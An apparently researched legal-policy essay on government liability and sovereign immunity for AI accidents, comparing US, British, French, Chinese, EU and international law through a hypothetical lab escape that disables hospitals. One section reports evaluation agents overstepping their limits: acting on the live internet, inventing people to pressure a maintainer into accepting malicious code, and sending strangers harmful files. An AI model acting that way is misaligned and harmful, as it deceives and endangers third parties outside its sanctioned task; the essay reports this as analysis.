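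The widows could still try to prove their case in some other way, but five men who sued Jeppesen Dataplan, a Boeing subsidiary, could not. They said the company had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to secret prisons, where interrogators tortured them. The United States was not a defendant, but it joined the case to claim the privilege. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit by six votes to five before the company had answered the complaint. The majority thought that any trial of the company's role would risk revealing secrets, even if the men could rely on public information. It suggested that the government could pay the men voluntarily or that Congress could pass private bills to compensate them, the method Congress had largely abandoned in 1946.

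Secrecy would do the most damage to version A, the families' good case, because it could let a contractor that broke its instructions escape liability. The families might be able to trace the attack to the laboratory using the hospitals' own network logs. But they need the directive to prove that the contractor broke its instructions, and the Secretary of Energy could claim the privilege over it. The contractor might also say that it needs other classified documents to show that an official approved an exception. Courts dismiss cases where the privilege deprives a defendant of a valid defense.

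A judge could limit the damage by first reading the documents in private to check whether the supposed defense is real. The government may also have less to hide after an accident than before it, since thirty deaths in two countries would be hard to keep secret. But the accident in *Reynolds* was public knowledge, and the widows still didn't get the report.

### What happened when the government took over the railways

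A takeover also raises a question of timing, because some people will already have claims against the company. The United States faced this question when President Woodrow Wilson took control of the country's railways on 28 December 1917, during the First World War. The companies still owned the railways, but the government ran them until March 1920 through a Director General of Railroads, a post first held by William McAdoo.

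Trains still hit people and lost luggage while the railways were under federal control, and someone had to be liable. Section 10 of the Federal Control Act of 1918 kept the railways subject to the existing laws and liabilities of carriers, according to a later U.S. Supreme Court opinion. McAdoo then ordered that claims arising from federal operation be brought against him "and not otherwise", as quoted by the Arkansas Supreme Court.

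The Supreme Court sorted out the results in *Missouri Pacific Railroad Company v. Ault* (1921). An Arkansas court had awarded a worker named Ault $50 as a debt and $390 as a penalty, because state law punished railways that were slow to pay the wages of workers they dismissed. It had entered judgment against both the company and the Director General. The Supreme Court's answers depended on when a claim arose and what it was for:

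| Claim | Against the company | Against the government |
|---|---|---|
| Arose before the takeover | Yes, as though no takeover had happened | No |
| Compensation for harm under federal operation | No | Yes |
| State penalties for conduct under federal operation | No | No |

Ault could keep the $50 against the Director General but lost the $390, because the government had agreed to compensate people but not to be punished. A shipper called Owens lost $21 the same day. North Carolina law penalized railways for late deliveries, but in *Norfolk-Southern Railroad v. Owens* the Court held that the company did not owe a penalty for a delay while the government was in charge, and Owens could not collect it from the government either.

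If the government took over OpenAI on the same terms, anyone with a claim over the July 2026 break-in could still sue the company. Collecting might be difficult, because section 10 also stopped claimants from seizing property under federal control, which for an AI company would presumably include its models and computers. California could also still seek civil penalties for earlier conduct. The court-ordered changes to how OpenAI develops its models would be much harder to keep, since a state generally can't tell a federal agency how to run a laboratory.

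With AI, the careless act may also come long before the injury. A company might train a model badly in 2026, and the model might injure someone in 2027, after a government takeover. On the railways, a careless act and the crash it caused usually happened on the same day. Under *Ault*, the claim would probably arise at the injury, which suggests that the victim should sue the government. The victim would reply that the company had designed a defective product before it lost control. Congress would be wise to specify in the takeover statute who is liable in such cases.

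The railway precedent is more encouraging for victims than it first appears. Congress took over a whole industry in wartime and still let people recover ordinary damages. Section 10, which predated the FTCA by 28 years, had no discretionary function exception.

### Do AI companies want the state's protection?

In September 2026, Alex Karp, the chief executive of the software company Palantir, suggested that AI companies facing unlimited liability had only one way out, which was to tell the government, "Nationalise us, please." He said he believed they wanted this because otherwise every one of his clients would sue them (NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*). Asianet Newsable's *PLTR CEO Alex Karp Calls For AI Accountability* reports that he was talking about companies whose data and business ideas AI developers might absorb, so the suits he had in mind were not mainly about accidents.

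Karp offered no evidence about anyone's motives. He also has a commercial interest, since he recommends that businesses use open models with other software on top, which is roughly what Palantir provides. Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech's worst nightmare* (2026) notes that neither Amodei nor OpenAI's Sam Altman mentions nationalization when calling for government involvement. They were asking for regulation, which normally leaves a company liable to the people it harms. Anthropic's behavior also fits badly with Karp's theory. It resisted a Defense Production Act order that would have come with a statutory shield, though it had other reasons to resist.

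The price would also be high. Karp imagined companies offering the government half of their business, and NDTV reports that Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of at least $1 trillion. Half of $1 trillion would pay for 250 accidents the size of the hospital case. The bargain makes sense only for owners who expect a catastrophe or think their shares will soon be worth very little anyway.

Karp's argument is stronger on the law, at least for future claims. After a takeover on the railway model, the company would no longer be liable for new accidents, and nobody would owe state penalties for them. Copyright law can protect a contractor even without a takeover. Under section 1498 of Title 28, if a contractor copies protected work for the government with its authorization or consent, the copyright owner can sue only the United States, in the Court of Federal Claims. An AI company that trained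 its models under such a contract would not face new copyright suits over that training. Authors who say it had already copied their books for its own commercial models could still sue it.

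## Foreign states and international projects

Congress wrote the exceptions that protect a federal AI laboratory, and the Supreme Court read the most important one broadly. Britain and France also started from the idea that the sovereign can do no wrong, but neither gives its government as much protection today.

### Britain's Crown Proceedings Act

Until 1947 nobody could sue the British central government, which lawyers call the Crown, for a tort. People sued an individual official instead, and the government usually paid. In 1946 judges objected to claims against officials who had nothing to do with the accidents, and Parliament responded with the *Crown Proceedings Act 1947*. The Act makes the Crown liable in tort as it would be "if it were a private person of full age and capacity", including for torts by its "servants or agents" and for dangers on property it controls.

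The FTCA makes a similar comparison with a private person, but the British Act has no discretionary function exception and no exclusion for injuries abroad. Judges limit the government's liability mainly through ordinary negligence law. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), for example, seven young offenders on a training exercise on an island took a yacht and damaged another one after the three officers in charge went to bed. The government argued that liability would make officials too timid to try new ways of reforming offenders. Lord Reid replied that public servants were "made of sterner stuff", and the House of Lords held that the government could owe a duty of care to the damaged yacht's owners.

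Even strict liability is possible in principle. Under *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), an occupier who brings something dangerous onto his land may have to pay if it escapes, and the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 doesn't exempt the Crown. But the rule protects only interests in land, so families couldn't use it to claim for the deaths of relatives.

### What the AI Security Institute's test runs did to outsiders

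AI agents run by a British government body have already acted against outsiders. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the most capable models, gave agents a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). In ten of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organizations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

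In the most serious case, the agent tried to put malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. The agent also sent strangers messages and files, some of them harmful, to get them or their AI coding tools to run malicious code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were alert.

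Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* notes that the UK government oversees the institute, so a compensation claim by the maintainer would fall under the 1947 Act. The Act's phrase "servants or agents" does not cover an AI agent, so the maintainer would have to show that AISI's staff were careless.

AISI has published much of the evidence for this. Its staff deliberately gave the agents open internet access and had no system for watching the runs as they happened. AISI admits it didn't reassess the risk quickly enough as models improved. In its defense, it says other evaluators commonly used the same settings. A judge would take common practice into account, but could still find the whole field careless.

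The claim would probably fail anyway, because the maintainer lost little except time. English negligence law compensates mainly for injury and damaged property. It seldom covers purely financial loss, and it does not cover anxiety that falls short of a psychiatric illness. (Data protection law does allow compensation for distress and binds the Crown, so people whose details the agent looked up might have a separate claim.)

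If the malicious code had been accepted and shut down a hospital, the families of patients who died would have an ordinary negligence case. The government could not have the case dismissed by showing that the choice to allow internet access was open to policy analysis. Foreign families could also sue in London, where judges have heard tort claims by Iraqi civilians against the UK Ministry of Defence over events in Iraq.

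### France pays for dangerous activities without fault

The Texas City victims lost in the US Supreme Court because officials had made policy choices about the fertilizer that exploded. Victims of a similar disaster had won in a French court three decades earlier.

During the First World War, the French army stockpiled explosives in the fort of La Double-Couronne, near houses in Saint-Denis, north of Paris. On 4 March 1916 the fort blew up, killing around thirty people. A property owner asked the war minister for compensation, and the minister refused. In *Regnault-Desroziers* (1919), the Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, annulled the refusal and sent him back to the minister to have his compensation calculated. The court reasoned that the army had created risks beyond those neighbors normally bear, so the state had to pay whether or not anyone was at fault.

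The old maxim that the sovereign can do no wrong was not much of an obstacle to state liability. *Section III* (2020), a chapter of a French treatise on administrative law, argues that nineteenth-century judges treated the state as infallible but not immune from liability. They would not find it at fault, but they could still make it pay.

In *Thouzellier* (1956), young offenders escaped during an outing from a reform school and burgled a house nearby. The facts are close to those in *Dorset Yacht*, but the owner didn't have to show that the guards were careless. The state was liable for the resulting harm because it had adopted freer methods of reform that put third parties at special risk. Under the FTCA, the government would probably have used that policy choice as its defense.

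French lawyers often justify such rules by saying that a few people should not bear the burden of something done for everyone's benefit. That argument is about fairness, so it holds even if liability doesn't change how officials behave.

If the laboratory in the hospital case belonged to the French state, the families would have a good argument in both versions that testing a system able to disable hospitals is exceptionally dangerous. In version B, the officials had also weighed that danger themselves. Distance might be a problem because *Regnault-Desroziers* was about neighbors, but in 1987 the Conseil d'Etat let a bank recover for a robbery by prisoners on release programs without requiring the bank to be near the prison. No French court has applied these precedents to AI, and in 2010 the Conseil d'Etat refused to extend no-fault liability to military operations abroad.

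A jurist commenting on the 1919 decision feared that the state would end up paying for pure accidents and even for criminal attacks on its munitions depots. In the case of an AI laboratory, the state would have to pay even if a foreign spy released the system. This is a real drawback of the French rule, but the alternative is to leave the patients uncompensated.

### China's State Compensation Law

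China's State Compensation Law, in force since 1995, lets people claim compensation when state bodies or their staff infringe their rights while exercising official powers. Most of the administrative wrongs it lists are abuses of power, such as unlawful detention, violence and illegal fines. A laboratory accident doesn't fit that list well. When lawmakers drafted the statute, they left harm from badly managed roads and bridges to ordinary civil law, and victims of an accident at a state laboratory might have to use civil law too.

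The statute also fixes the payment for a death at 20 times the national average annual wage, or about 2.5 million yuan (roughly $370,000). Thirty deaths would cost the state about $11 million. Foreigners can claim, but China may restrict their rights if their own country restricts those of Chinese citizens.

| Government being sued at home | Must victims prove fault? | Does a policy choice protect it? | Can people injured abroad claim? |
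|---|---|---|---|
| United States, under the FTCA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Britain | Normally | Sometimes, but not by statute | Yes, with limits for some military operations |
| France | Not for exceptional dangers | No, for exceptional dangers | Probably, except for military operations |
| China | They must normally show an unlawful act | Mostly, because lawful acts fall outside the statute | Unclear, and subject to reciprocity |

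### The European Union's product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from 9 December 2026, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products without proof of fault. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It has no exemption for public bodies, and its definition of a manufacturer covers any "natural or legal person" who develops a product. A state agency or a public university could therefore count as a manufacturer.

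But the directive applies only if somebody supplies the product, or first uses it, in the course of a commercial activity. The activity can be commercial even if nobody pays. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish public hospital had prepared a defective fluid that ruined a donated kidney. The county government that owned the hospital argued that free public healthcare was not a business. The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument under the directive's predecessor.

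A government that offered patients a free medical AI system would therefore probably be covered, but a secret laboratory still testing a system for the state's own purposes probably would not be, because nobody had put the system to commercial use. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the hospitals could not recover their own losses even from a commercial developer.

### Suing a foreign state in an American court

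A state is normally immune in other countries' courts too. In the United States, the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act (FSIA) of 1976 makes a foreign state immune unless the case fits one of the Act's exceptions. Two of these exceptions could matter for AI accidents.

- The commercial-activity exception allows suits based on a foreign state's business dealings if they have a sufficient connection to the United States, such as a direct effect there. Judges look at what the state did, not why. Buying boots is commercial even if they are for the army.
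- The tort exception allows claims for injury, death or property damage in the United States. Congress excluded discretionary functions here as well, so a foreign government can use much the same defense as an American agency.

In *Doe v. Ethiopia* (2017), a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., made the tort exception almost useless against remote attacks. An Ethiopian-born American living in Maryland had opened an email attachment that installed spyware, which recorded his internet calls and sent them to a server in Ethiopia. His computer was in Maryland, but the court held that the exception applies only if the "entire tort" occurs in the United States. Ethiopia was immune because people abroad had planned the spying and sent the program.

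A court in the same district had allowed a suit against Chile in 1980 over the murder of Orlando Letelier, a former Chilean ambassador killed by a car bomb in Washington. The agents who killed him had acted on American soil, but an AI system can do its damage from a foreign laboratory. Families might argue that the system had copied itself onto American servers and acted from there. That would probably not help them, because the carelessness they have to prove would still have happened abroad.

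The text of the exception does not clearly require this result. It refers to injury or damage "occurring in the United States" but doesn't specify where the careless act must occur. England's Court of Appeal read the corresponding British exception more broadly in *Shehabi v Bahrain* (2024), letting two dissidents sue over spyware on their computers in Britain although Bahrain's agents had allegedly operated it from abroad. Bahrain appealed to the UK Supreme Court. Canada's statute removes immunity for deaths and injuries that occur in Canada and has no discretionary function exclusion. The Ontario families in the original hospital case might therefore be able to sue the United States in Ontario.

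An American court might also find that a foreign state's cyber operation was a discretionary function. In *Broidy Capital Management v. Qatar* (2020), a Republican fundraiser accused Qatar of hacking his emails. The federal appeals court for the western states dismissed his claims, finding that the alleged espionage was discretionary and not commercial.

### *Missouri v. China*

In April 2020, Missouri sued China, its Communist Party and seven other bodies over COVID-19. The case is the closest there has been to a test of suing China over a laboratory accident. Missouri made four claims, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws (2025): public nuisance, abnormally dangerous activity, letting the virus spread, and hoarding protective equipment. Abnormally dangerous activity is a strict liability claim, the type Weil favors for AI.

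The trial judge held that China was immune from all four claims. An appeals court revived only the hoarding claim, which it treated as commercial activity. Missouri could therefore pursue its claim that China had cornered the market in masks, but not its claim over activity it called abnormally dangerous.

China refused to take part, but the FSIA still required Missouri to present satisfactory evidence before it could win. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum and Judgment* (2025) accepted the state's uncontested evidence and awarded $24,488,825,457. The judge noted that American agencies disagreed about whether the virus had come from an infected animal or a laboratory, but he did not have to settle that question to decide a case about hoarding. Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025) explains that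 Missouri's expert estimated the state's lost tax revenue between 2020 and 2051 at more than $8 billion, and that antitrust law tripled this amount to produce the award.

By November 2026 there was no public report that Missouri had collected any of this. Winning a judgment against a foreign state does not remove its property's immunity from seizure, which is broader than the state's own immunity from suit. Missouri can seize property of China and its political subdivisions only if the defendants own it, they use it for business in the United States, and it is connected to the commercial activity in the case. Here that means property used to hoard protective equipment, and according to Transnational Litigation Blog, it is hard to imagine what that would be. China's US Treasury bonds do not appear to qualify.

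Missouri's attorney general, Catherine Hanaway, has nonetheless promised to recover "every dollar we can", starting with assets such as farmland, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office. In November 2025 she sent the judgment through diplomatic channels for delivery to six of the nine defendants. China's position changed somewhat the following August, when Hubei province hired an American law firm to fight the judgment (Wong, 2026, *China Hires Top U.S. Law Firm to Fight $24.5 Billion COVID-19 Ruling*). Missouri replied that the challenge came too late (The Epoch Times, 2026, *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应*).

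Mississippi won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion. About $20.8 billion of that is a penalty of $1,000 for each of roughly 20.8 million pieces of protective equipment. According to Transnational Litigation Blog, the penalty is unlawful for most of the defendants, because the FSIA forbids punitive damages against a foreign state itself.

China also responded in its own courts. The city of Wuhan, the Wuhan Institute of Virology and the Chinese Academy of Sciences sued Missouri and its current and former attorneys general for defamation, and a Wuhan court announced in November 2026 that it had accepted the case. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) reports that they demanded 356.44 billion yuan ($53.44 billion), more than twice Missouri's award. A Chinese statute in force since 2024 lets Chinese courts give a foreign state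 less immunity if that state has given China less. International lawyers told Hancock (2025) that the countersuit made Missouri even less likely to collect and could expose American assets abroad to retaliation.

An American judge who wanted to help AI victims by narrowing China's immunity would have to consider what Chinese judges might do to American property in response. This risk is a reason to leave such disputes to diplomats, but victims would then have no remedy when the diplomats have other priorities.

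### *Germany v. Italy*

Italian courts tried to make an exception for the worst wrongs. German forces had deported Luigi Ferrini in 1944 to work in the arms industry. He sued Germany in Italy, and in 2004 Italy's highest court let his case proceed. Germany then took Italy to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states.

In 2012 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) ruled for Germany against Italy by twelve votes to three. It held that a state keeps its immunity even when its armed forces have committed grave crimes, because immunity determines which court may hear a claim, not whether the conduct was lawful. It suggested that the two governments negotiate over victims whom Germany had never compensated. In 2014 Italy's Constitutional Court refused to give the ruling full effect. Germany sued again in 2022, and Italy set up a fund to compensate its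 citizens for the harm Germany had done to them.

The ICJ limited its reasoning about torts to armed forces in wartime, so it did not decide whether a civilian AI laboratory is immune when it causes deaths in another country. But the victims' families could not overcome immunity merely by showing how severe the accident was.

### State against state

Canada could bring a claim against the United States for the deaths in Ontario under the law of state responsibility, which makes one state answerable to another for breaking its international obligations. Canada would have to show that the conduct counts as the United States' own and that it broke such an obligation.

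Lawyers call the first of these attribution. Under rules that a UN legal commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for what its officials do, even when they exceed their instructions. It is responsible for a private company's conduct in fewer cases, mainly when the company exercises public authority or acts under the state's direction or control. In version A, the United States could argue that the contractor ignored the directive on its own initiative. Canada would reply that federal officials failed to supervise the laboratory, and that their failure is attributable to the United States.

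The obligation most likely to apply is due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to its neighbors. A state must take more care when an activity is more dangerous. In a famous case, fumes from a smelter in Trail, British Columbia, damaged crops and trees in Washington State, and arbitrators held in 1941 that Canada was responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

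International law has no discretionary function exception. In version B, Canada could use the officials' decision to put speed ahead of safety as evidence, though the United States could argue that it had taken reasonable precautions. Careful states don't normally have to pay for accidents, except under treaties on a few subjects, such as nuclear and space damage. Some governments, including Britain's, doubt that states have yet accepted a binding due diligence rule for computer networks.

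If Canada won, the United States would owe full reparation. It would have to restore what it could, compensate for the rest and perhaps apologize. But Canada might have no court that could hear its claim. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states consent, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s after Nicaragua sued it. The smelter case could be heard because Canada had agreed to arbitrate.

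The families also have no control over Canada's claim. The ICJ said in the *Barcelona Traction* case (1970) that a government may decide whether to pursue a claim for its nationals, how far to take it and when to drop it. Canada might give up the claim in return for a trade deal. If it received compensation, international law would not clearly require it to pass the money on to the families. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, fallout forced farmers in several European countries to destroy produce or keep animals from sale, but no government brought a claim against the Soviet Union.

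Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that cross-border harm is built into how companies develop and deploy AI, while liability law remains mostly national. She wants countries to consider shared compensation arrangements but recognizes that rivalry over AI makes them hard to agree on. Rival governments are also the least likely to admit fault for an accident.

### International organizations

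Governments might build AGI together to avoid rivalry. A joint project could be safer than several competing ones, but people it harmed could have even fewer legal remedies.

The UN's immunity comes from a 1946 treaty. In October 2010, cholera broke out in Haiti near a camp of UN peacekeepers from Nepal, whose sewage had contaminated a river. The epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. Some 5,000 victims asked the UN for compensation, and in 2013 it refused to consider their claims, partly because that would involve reviewing "political and policy matters". An American agency would have relied on the discretionary function exception in much the same way, but a judge would have decided whether the exception applied.

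The victims sued in New York, arguing that the UN had lost its immunity by failing to provide a way to settle private claims, which the 1946 treaty requires. In *Georges v. United Nations* (2016), a federal appeals court held that the UN's immunity did not depend on meeting that requirement. The UN apologized later that year and proposed spending $400 million on fighting cholera and helping victims, but governments contributed only a small part of the money.

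Other organizations have less protection in American courts. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that lends to businesses, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers sued, saying the plant had ruined their water and air. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court held seven to one that a 1945 statute gives international organizations only the immunity that foreign governments have today, so the exceptions in the FSIA apply to them. The plaintiffs still lost, because an appeals court found in 2021 that their case was essentially about conduct in India rather than business the IFC had carried on in the United States.

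A joint AGI project's protection from lawsuits would depend largely on what its founding governments wrote into its treaty. The European Space Agency's treaty grants it broad immunity but allows claims over accidents involving its motor vehicles. If an AGI project copied those terms, the families of patients killed by its AI system could not sue it. The European Court of Human Rights has said since 1999 that judges should consider whether people have a reasonable alternative to suing an international body. But in 2013 it upheld the UN's immunity against a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, who had no such alternative.

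Suing the member governments would also be difficult. The International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, owing hundreds of millions of pounds, and Britain's highest court later held that creditors could not collect from its members. A US appeals court reached a similar conclusion in 2010, after two men sued in Hawaii because they feared that the particle collider at CERN would create a black hole and destroy the earth. The court held that the US government, which had helped pay for the collider, did not control CERN and so could not be blamed for the alleged injury.

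### The hospital case in other hands

If the laboratory belonged to the Chinese state and the same hospitals failed in Ohio and Ontario, the Ohio families could sue China in an American court. But under *Doe* the tort exception wouldn't apply, because the careless acts would have taken place in China. The ignored directive in version A would answer the discretionary function defense, but the tort exception still wouldn't apply. The families would have a better case if the laboratory had been selling access to the system, since they could then argue that the activity was commercial. They would still have to show that their case was based on the sales and not on a government experiment. If they won, they would, like Missouri, have difficulty finding property to seize.

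The Ontario families have the better statute this time, because the test in Canadian law is where the deaths occurred. Canadian law also allows a foreign state's commercial property to be seized even if it has no link to the accident. But China would probably ignore the case and might retaliate against Canadian property. In a Chinese court, both groups would have to show that the State Compensation Law covers the accident or sue the laboratory under civil law. The Chinese government controls the evidence and might deny that the system was its own.

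The American and Canadian governments could bring a claim against China for failing to take reasonable care. China has not accepted the ICJ's general jurisdiction, so the two governments would have to negotiate. They might get more for the families that way than any court could, especially if China wanted to prevent a wider confrontation, but the families would have no say in the settlement.

If an international body ran the laboratory under a treaty like the UN's, the suits against it would fail at the outset in both versions and both countries. Under a statute like the one in *Jam*, the Ohio families would face the same obstacles as in a suit against China. A private contractor might still be liable unless the treaty protected it too. Otherwise, the families would depend on the organization to waive its immunity or pay voluntarily, and the governments deciding whether it should do so would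 also have to provide the money.

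## Why damages may not deter a state as they deter a firm

If Congress let the Ohio families sue the United States on the same terms as they could sue a private company, and they won, the Treasury would pay them. The laboratory might still be no more careful next time, because the officials who decide how to test an AI system don't pay the damages, and usually their agency doesn't either.

### What a company saves by being careful

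In the standard economic model of accidents, a company chooses its precautions to make this total as small as possible:

cost of precautions + (chance of an accident × damages it would pay)

Suppose an AI developer can buy a better isolation system for $10 million before a risky test. The system cuts the chance of an escape from 3% to 1%, and an escape would do $1 billion of harm. Under strict liability the developer's expected damages are:

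- without the precaution, 0.03 × $1 billion = $30 million
- with the precaution, 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

The developer saves $20 million by spending $10 million, so it buys the isolation system. This works even if nobody at the company cares about strangers. Regulators don't need to know what isolation costs, because the company does the calculation with its own information.

Now suppose the developer owns only $400 million. It is judgment-proof for an accident of this size, because it can't lose more than it has. Buying the isolation system would cut its expected loss from $12 million to $4 million. That $8 million saving is less than the system's price, so the developer takes the risk. A company would need assets of roughly $500 million for the purchase to pay for itself.

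Negligence can work better for such a company, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986. A court that thought the isolation system a reasonable precaution would hold the developer liable only if it had gone without. Spending $10 million on the system would therefore remove the whole $12 million expected loss. But if the developer thought victims had less than about an 83% chance of proving carelessness, it would again save money by not buying the system. Weil's doubts about proving negligence after the Hugging Face break-in suggest that many developers would put the chance lower than that.

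In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) doubts that Weil's punitive damages for near misses would solve the problem for the largest disasters. Courts would estimate the risk of catastrophe inconsistently, and companies might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

Under Trout's alternative, the government would insure developers against disasters and charge a risk-based fee for each large training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risk in a survey. To encourage honesty, the government would pay them more for answers that turned out to be more common than respondents had predicted. In the example above, a fully risk-based fee would fall from $30 million to $10 million if the developer bought the isolation system. Even the company with $400 million would buy it, because the fee is due before anything goes wrong. It is much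 less certain that experts could tell a 3% risk from a 1% risk, and Trout accepts that the survey method needs more testing.

### The same choice in a government agency

Suppose a federal agency runs the test instead. It would pay $10 million for the isolation system out of its own budget. If the AI system escaped and a court awarded damages, the money would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation separate from the agency's budget, so the agency would not save any money by preventing the escape.

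Financially, the agency behaves like a company with no assets, even though the government behind it can pay damages. The precaution would still save the United States as a whole $20 million in expected damages, but the saving wouldn't appear in the budget of anyone deciding whether to take the precaution.

Officials care about more than their budgets, of course. An escape could bring hostile hearings or end a career. Suppose the official in charge would give up an amount P of the agency's budget to avoid those consequences. The isolation system cuts the chance of an escape by two percentage points, so it is worth buying if

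0.02 × P ≥ $10 million, which means P ≥ $500 million.

Thirty deaths might well do an official that much political damage, while a few hours of disruption probably wouldn't. The official may also have left before the accident, or secrecy may hide the project's role. If the chance of anyone connecting the official with an escape were only 50%, P would have to be $1 billion.

A race with a rival state makes this worse. Suppose the isolation system takes a month to install, and the official thinks losing that month is as bad as losing $40 million. The precaution then effectively costs $50 million, and P has to be at least $2.5 billion. Each extra $1 million the official assigns to the delay raises the required political cost by $50 million.

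| Who decides | Cost of the precaution | Expected saving | Buys it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company able to pay $1 billion | $10 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Company with $400 million | $10 million | $8 million | No |
| Agency concerned only with its budget | $10 million | Nothing | No |
| Official for whom an escape is as bad as losing $500 million | $10 million | $10 million | Only just |
| The same official, if delay costs $40 million | $50 million | $10 million | No |

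Most of P would arise without a lawsuit, because journalists would report thirty deaths whether or not the families could sue. Liability matters only if it pushes the political harm to the official past the threshold. If an escape alone did political harm equivalent to $450 million and a lawsuit added $100 million, the right to sue would lead the official to buy the isolation system. If the escape alone did $700 million of harm, the official would buy the system anyway. If the escape and the lawsuit together did $200 million of harm, the official still wouldn't buy it.

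### Where the money comes from

Congress used to decide such payments itself. In the country's first half-century, it compensated only about 6% of the people who petitioned, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025). Courts later took over most claims, but until the 1950s Congress usually still had to approve the money each year. A 1933 study found that it had refused to pay only 15 judgments in 70 years.

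In 1956 Congress created the Judgment Fund to pay judgments of up to $100,000 without a separate vote, and it removed that limit in 1977. The Fund is a permanent authority to pay qualifying awards of any size from the Treasury, so it has no balance that could run out. Before 1956, an agency that lost a lawsuit at least had its name put before the legislators who set its budget, but the Fund ended that routine.

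According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Judgment Fund can pay an award only if the award is final and monetary, the law authorizes payment from the Fund, and no other money is legally available. Staff usually process a complete electronic request within two weeks. Their computer system cannot accept amounts of $100 million or more, so an agency would have to enter a $1 billion award as at least eleven separate claims.

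Agencies have to repay the Treasury for only two kinds of award: those in disputes with contractors, under the Contract Disputes Act, and those for discrimination and whistleblower claims by federal employees, under the No FEAR Act of 2002. An agency that punished an employee for warning that an AI system was unsafe would therefore have to repay the Treasury for the employee's award, but not for damages if the system then killed people. Agencies also pay FTCA settlements of $2,500 or less from their own budgets, so a claim for a cracked windscreen could cost an agency more than a much larger claim that the Treasury pays.

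The Congressional Research Service notes that supporters of making agencies repay damages say it gives agencies a financial reason to avoid liability. But an agency that can't afford the repayment may ask Congress for more money. If Congress agrees, taxpayers pay and the agency loses only some time and goodwill.

From 2008 to 2025 the Treasury made 113,969 payments from the Fund, totaling about $60 billion, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund*. Traffic accidents were the most common type of claim but accounted for only about 2% of the money paid, while breach of contract accounted for roughly half. Spending rose from $1.5 billion to $14.2 billion in 2020, mostly because the government owed health insurers payments promised under the Affordable Care Act. A $1 billion award to the hospital victims would be large in a normal year, but the Treasury could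 pay it without asking Congress.

The Energy Department, which would be responsible for the laboratory in the hospital case, was one of the two largest users of the Fund, which paid out more than $13 billion on its behalf. Most of that money compensates power companies for nuclear waste that the department promised to start removing by 1998 but never collected. These payments don't clearly show that damages fail to change an agency's behavior, because the department can't open a permanent store for the waste unless Congress funds one.

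In 2026 the Trump administration also used the Fund to get things it wanted. Farah's *Trump admin pays out $1B offshore wind settlement* (2026) reports that it paid TotalEnergies $928 million after the company agreed to give up two offshore wind projects. Similar deals with three other companies brought the total to about $1.9 billion, and Taxpayers for Common Sense says no lawsuits had been filed. The Justice Department also planned a $1.776 billion fund for people who said the government had persecuted them, as part of a settlement of Donald Trump's own lawsuit against the tax authorities. Axios' *How Trump's $1.8B "anti-weaponization" fund works* (2026) explains that nobody could have appealed that fund's decisions and that the settlement did not require it to disclose payments. A federal judge blocked the plan in June.

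An official who can use the Fund to pay for a policy has little reason to fear a settlement as a financial loss. But the wind payments still had political consequences. Democratic lawmakers opened an investigation into the TotalEnergies deal, even though it cost the Interior Department's own budget nothing.

Suing the contractor that runs the laboratory might put more pressure on the Energy Department than suing the United States. The Judgment Fund pays awards against the government but not awards against its contractors. When the department reimburses a contractor for a judgment, the money should normally come from funds Congress gave the department for its own work. A $1 billion award would then draw on the same money as research and salaries.

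### Levinson's argument

Levinson (2000), in *Making Government Pay*, gave the best-known reason to doubt that damages deter governments. He was writing about constitutional violations and takings of property, not accidents, but his argument applies to both:

1. Officials act on political costs and benefits. They don't keep the money a careful agency saves.
2. When a government pays damages, taxpayers bear the cost.
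3. Money leaving the treasury has no predictable effect on the political fortunes of the people in charge.
4. So a court can't assume that making a government pay for harm will make its officials take that harm into account.

Company managers and government officials both pay damages with other people's money, but shareholders can respond to the loss more directly than voters can. When a company loses $1 billion, shareholders can sell their shares, and the chief executive may lose a bonus or a job as the price falls. Voters can't sell their stake in the Energy Department, and at an election they judge a whole government at once, including its record on wages and schools. Few will vote on one laboratory's safety procedures.

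The cost to each taxpayer is also tiny. A $1 billion award comes to about $3 for each person in the United States, and since the government borrows heavily, most people wouldn't notice even that. A city's budget, however, is small enough for one lawsuit to force cuts, and Serkin (2006) argues that local governments are so risk-averse that a large takings judgment may deter them too much. A city-run AI laboratory might therefore respond to liability much as a company does, and so might a small state university if it had to pay out of its own budget.

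Because step 3 is unpredictable, a payment can even have the opposite of its intended effect. Thirty bereaved families who have received nothing may campaign for years, appear at hearings and embarrass a candidate. If the Treasury pays them promptly, some will stop. Officials might therefore face less political trouble after a generous settlement than if the law had barred the claim.

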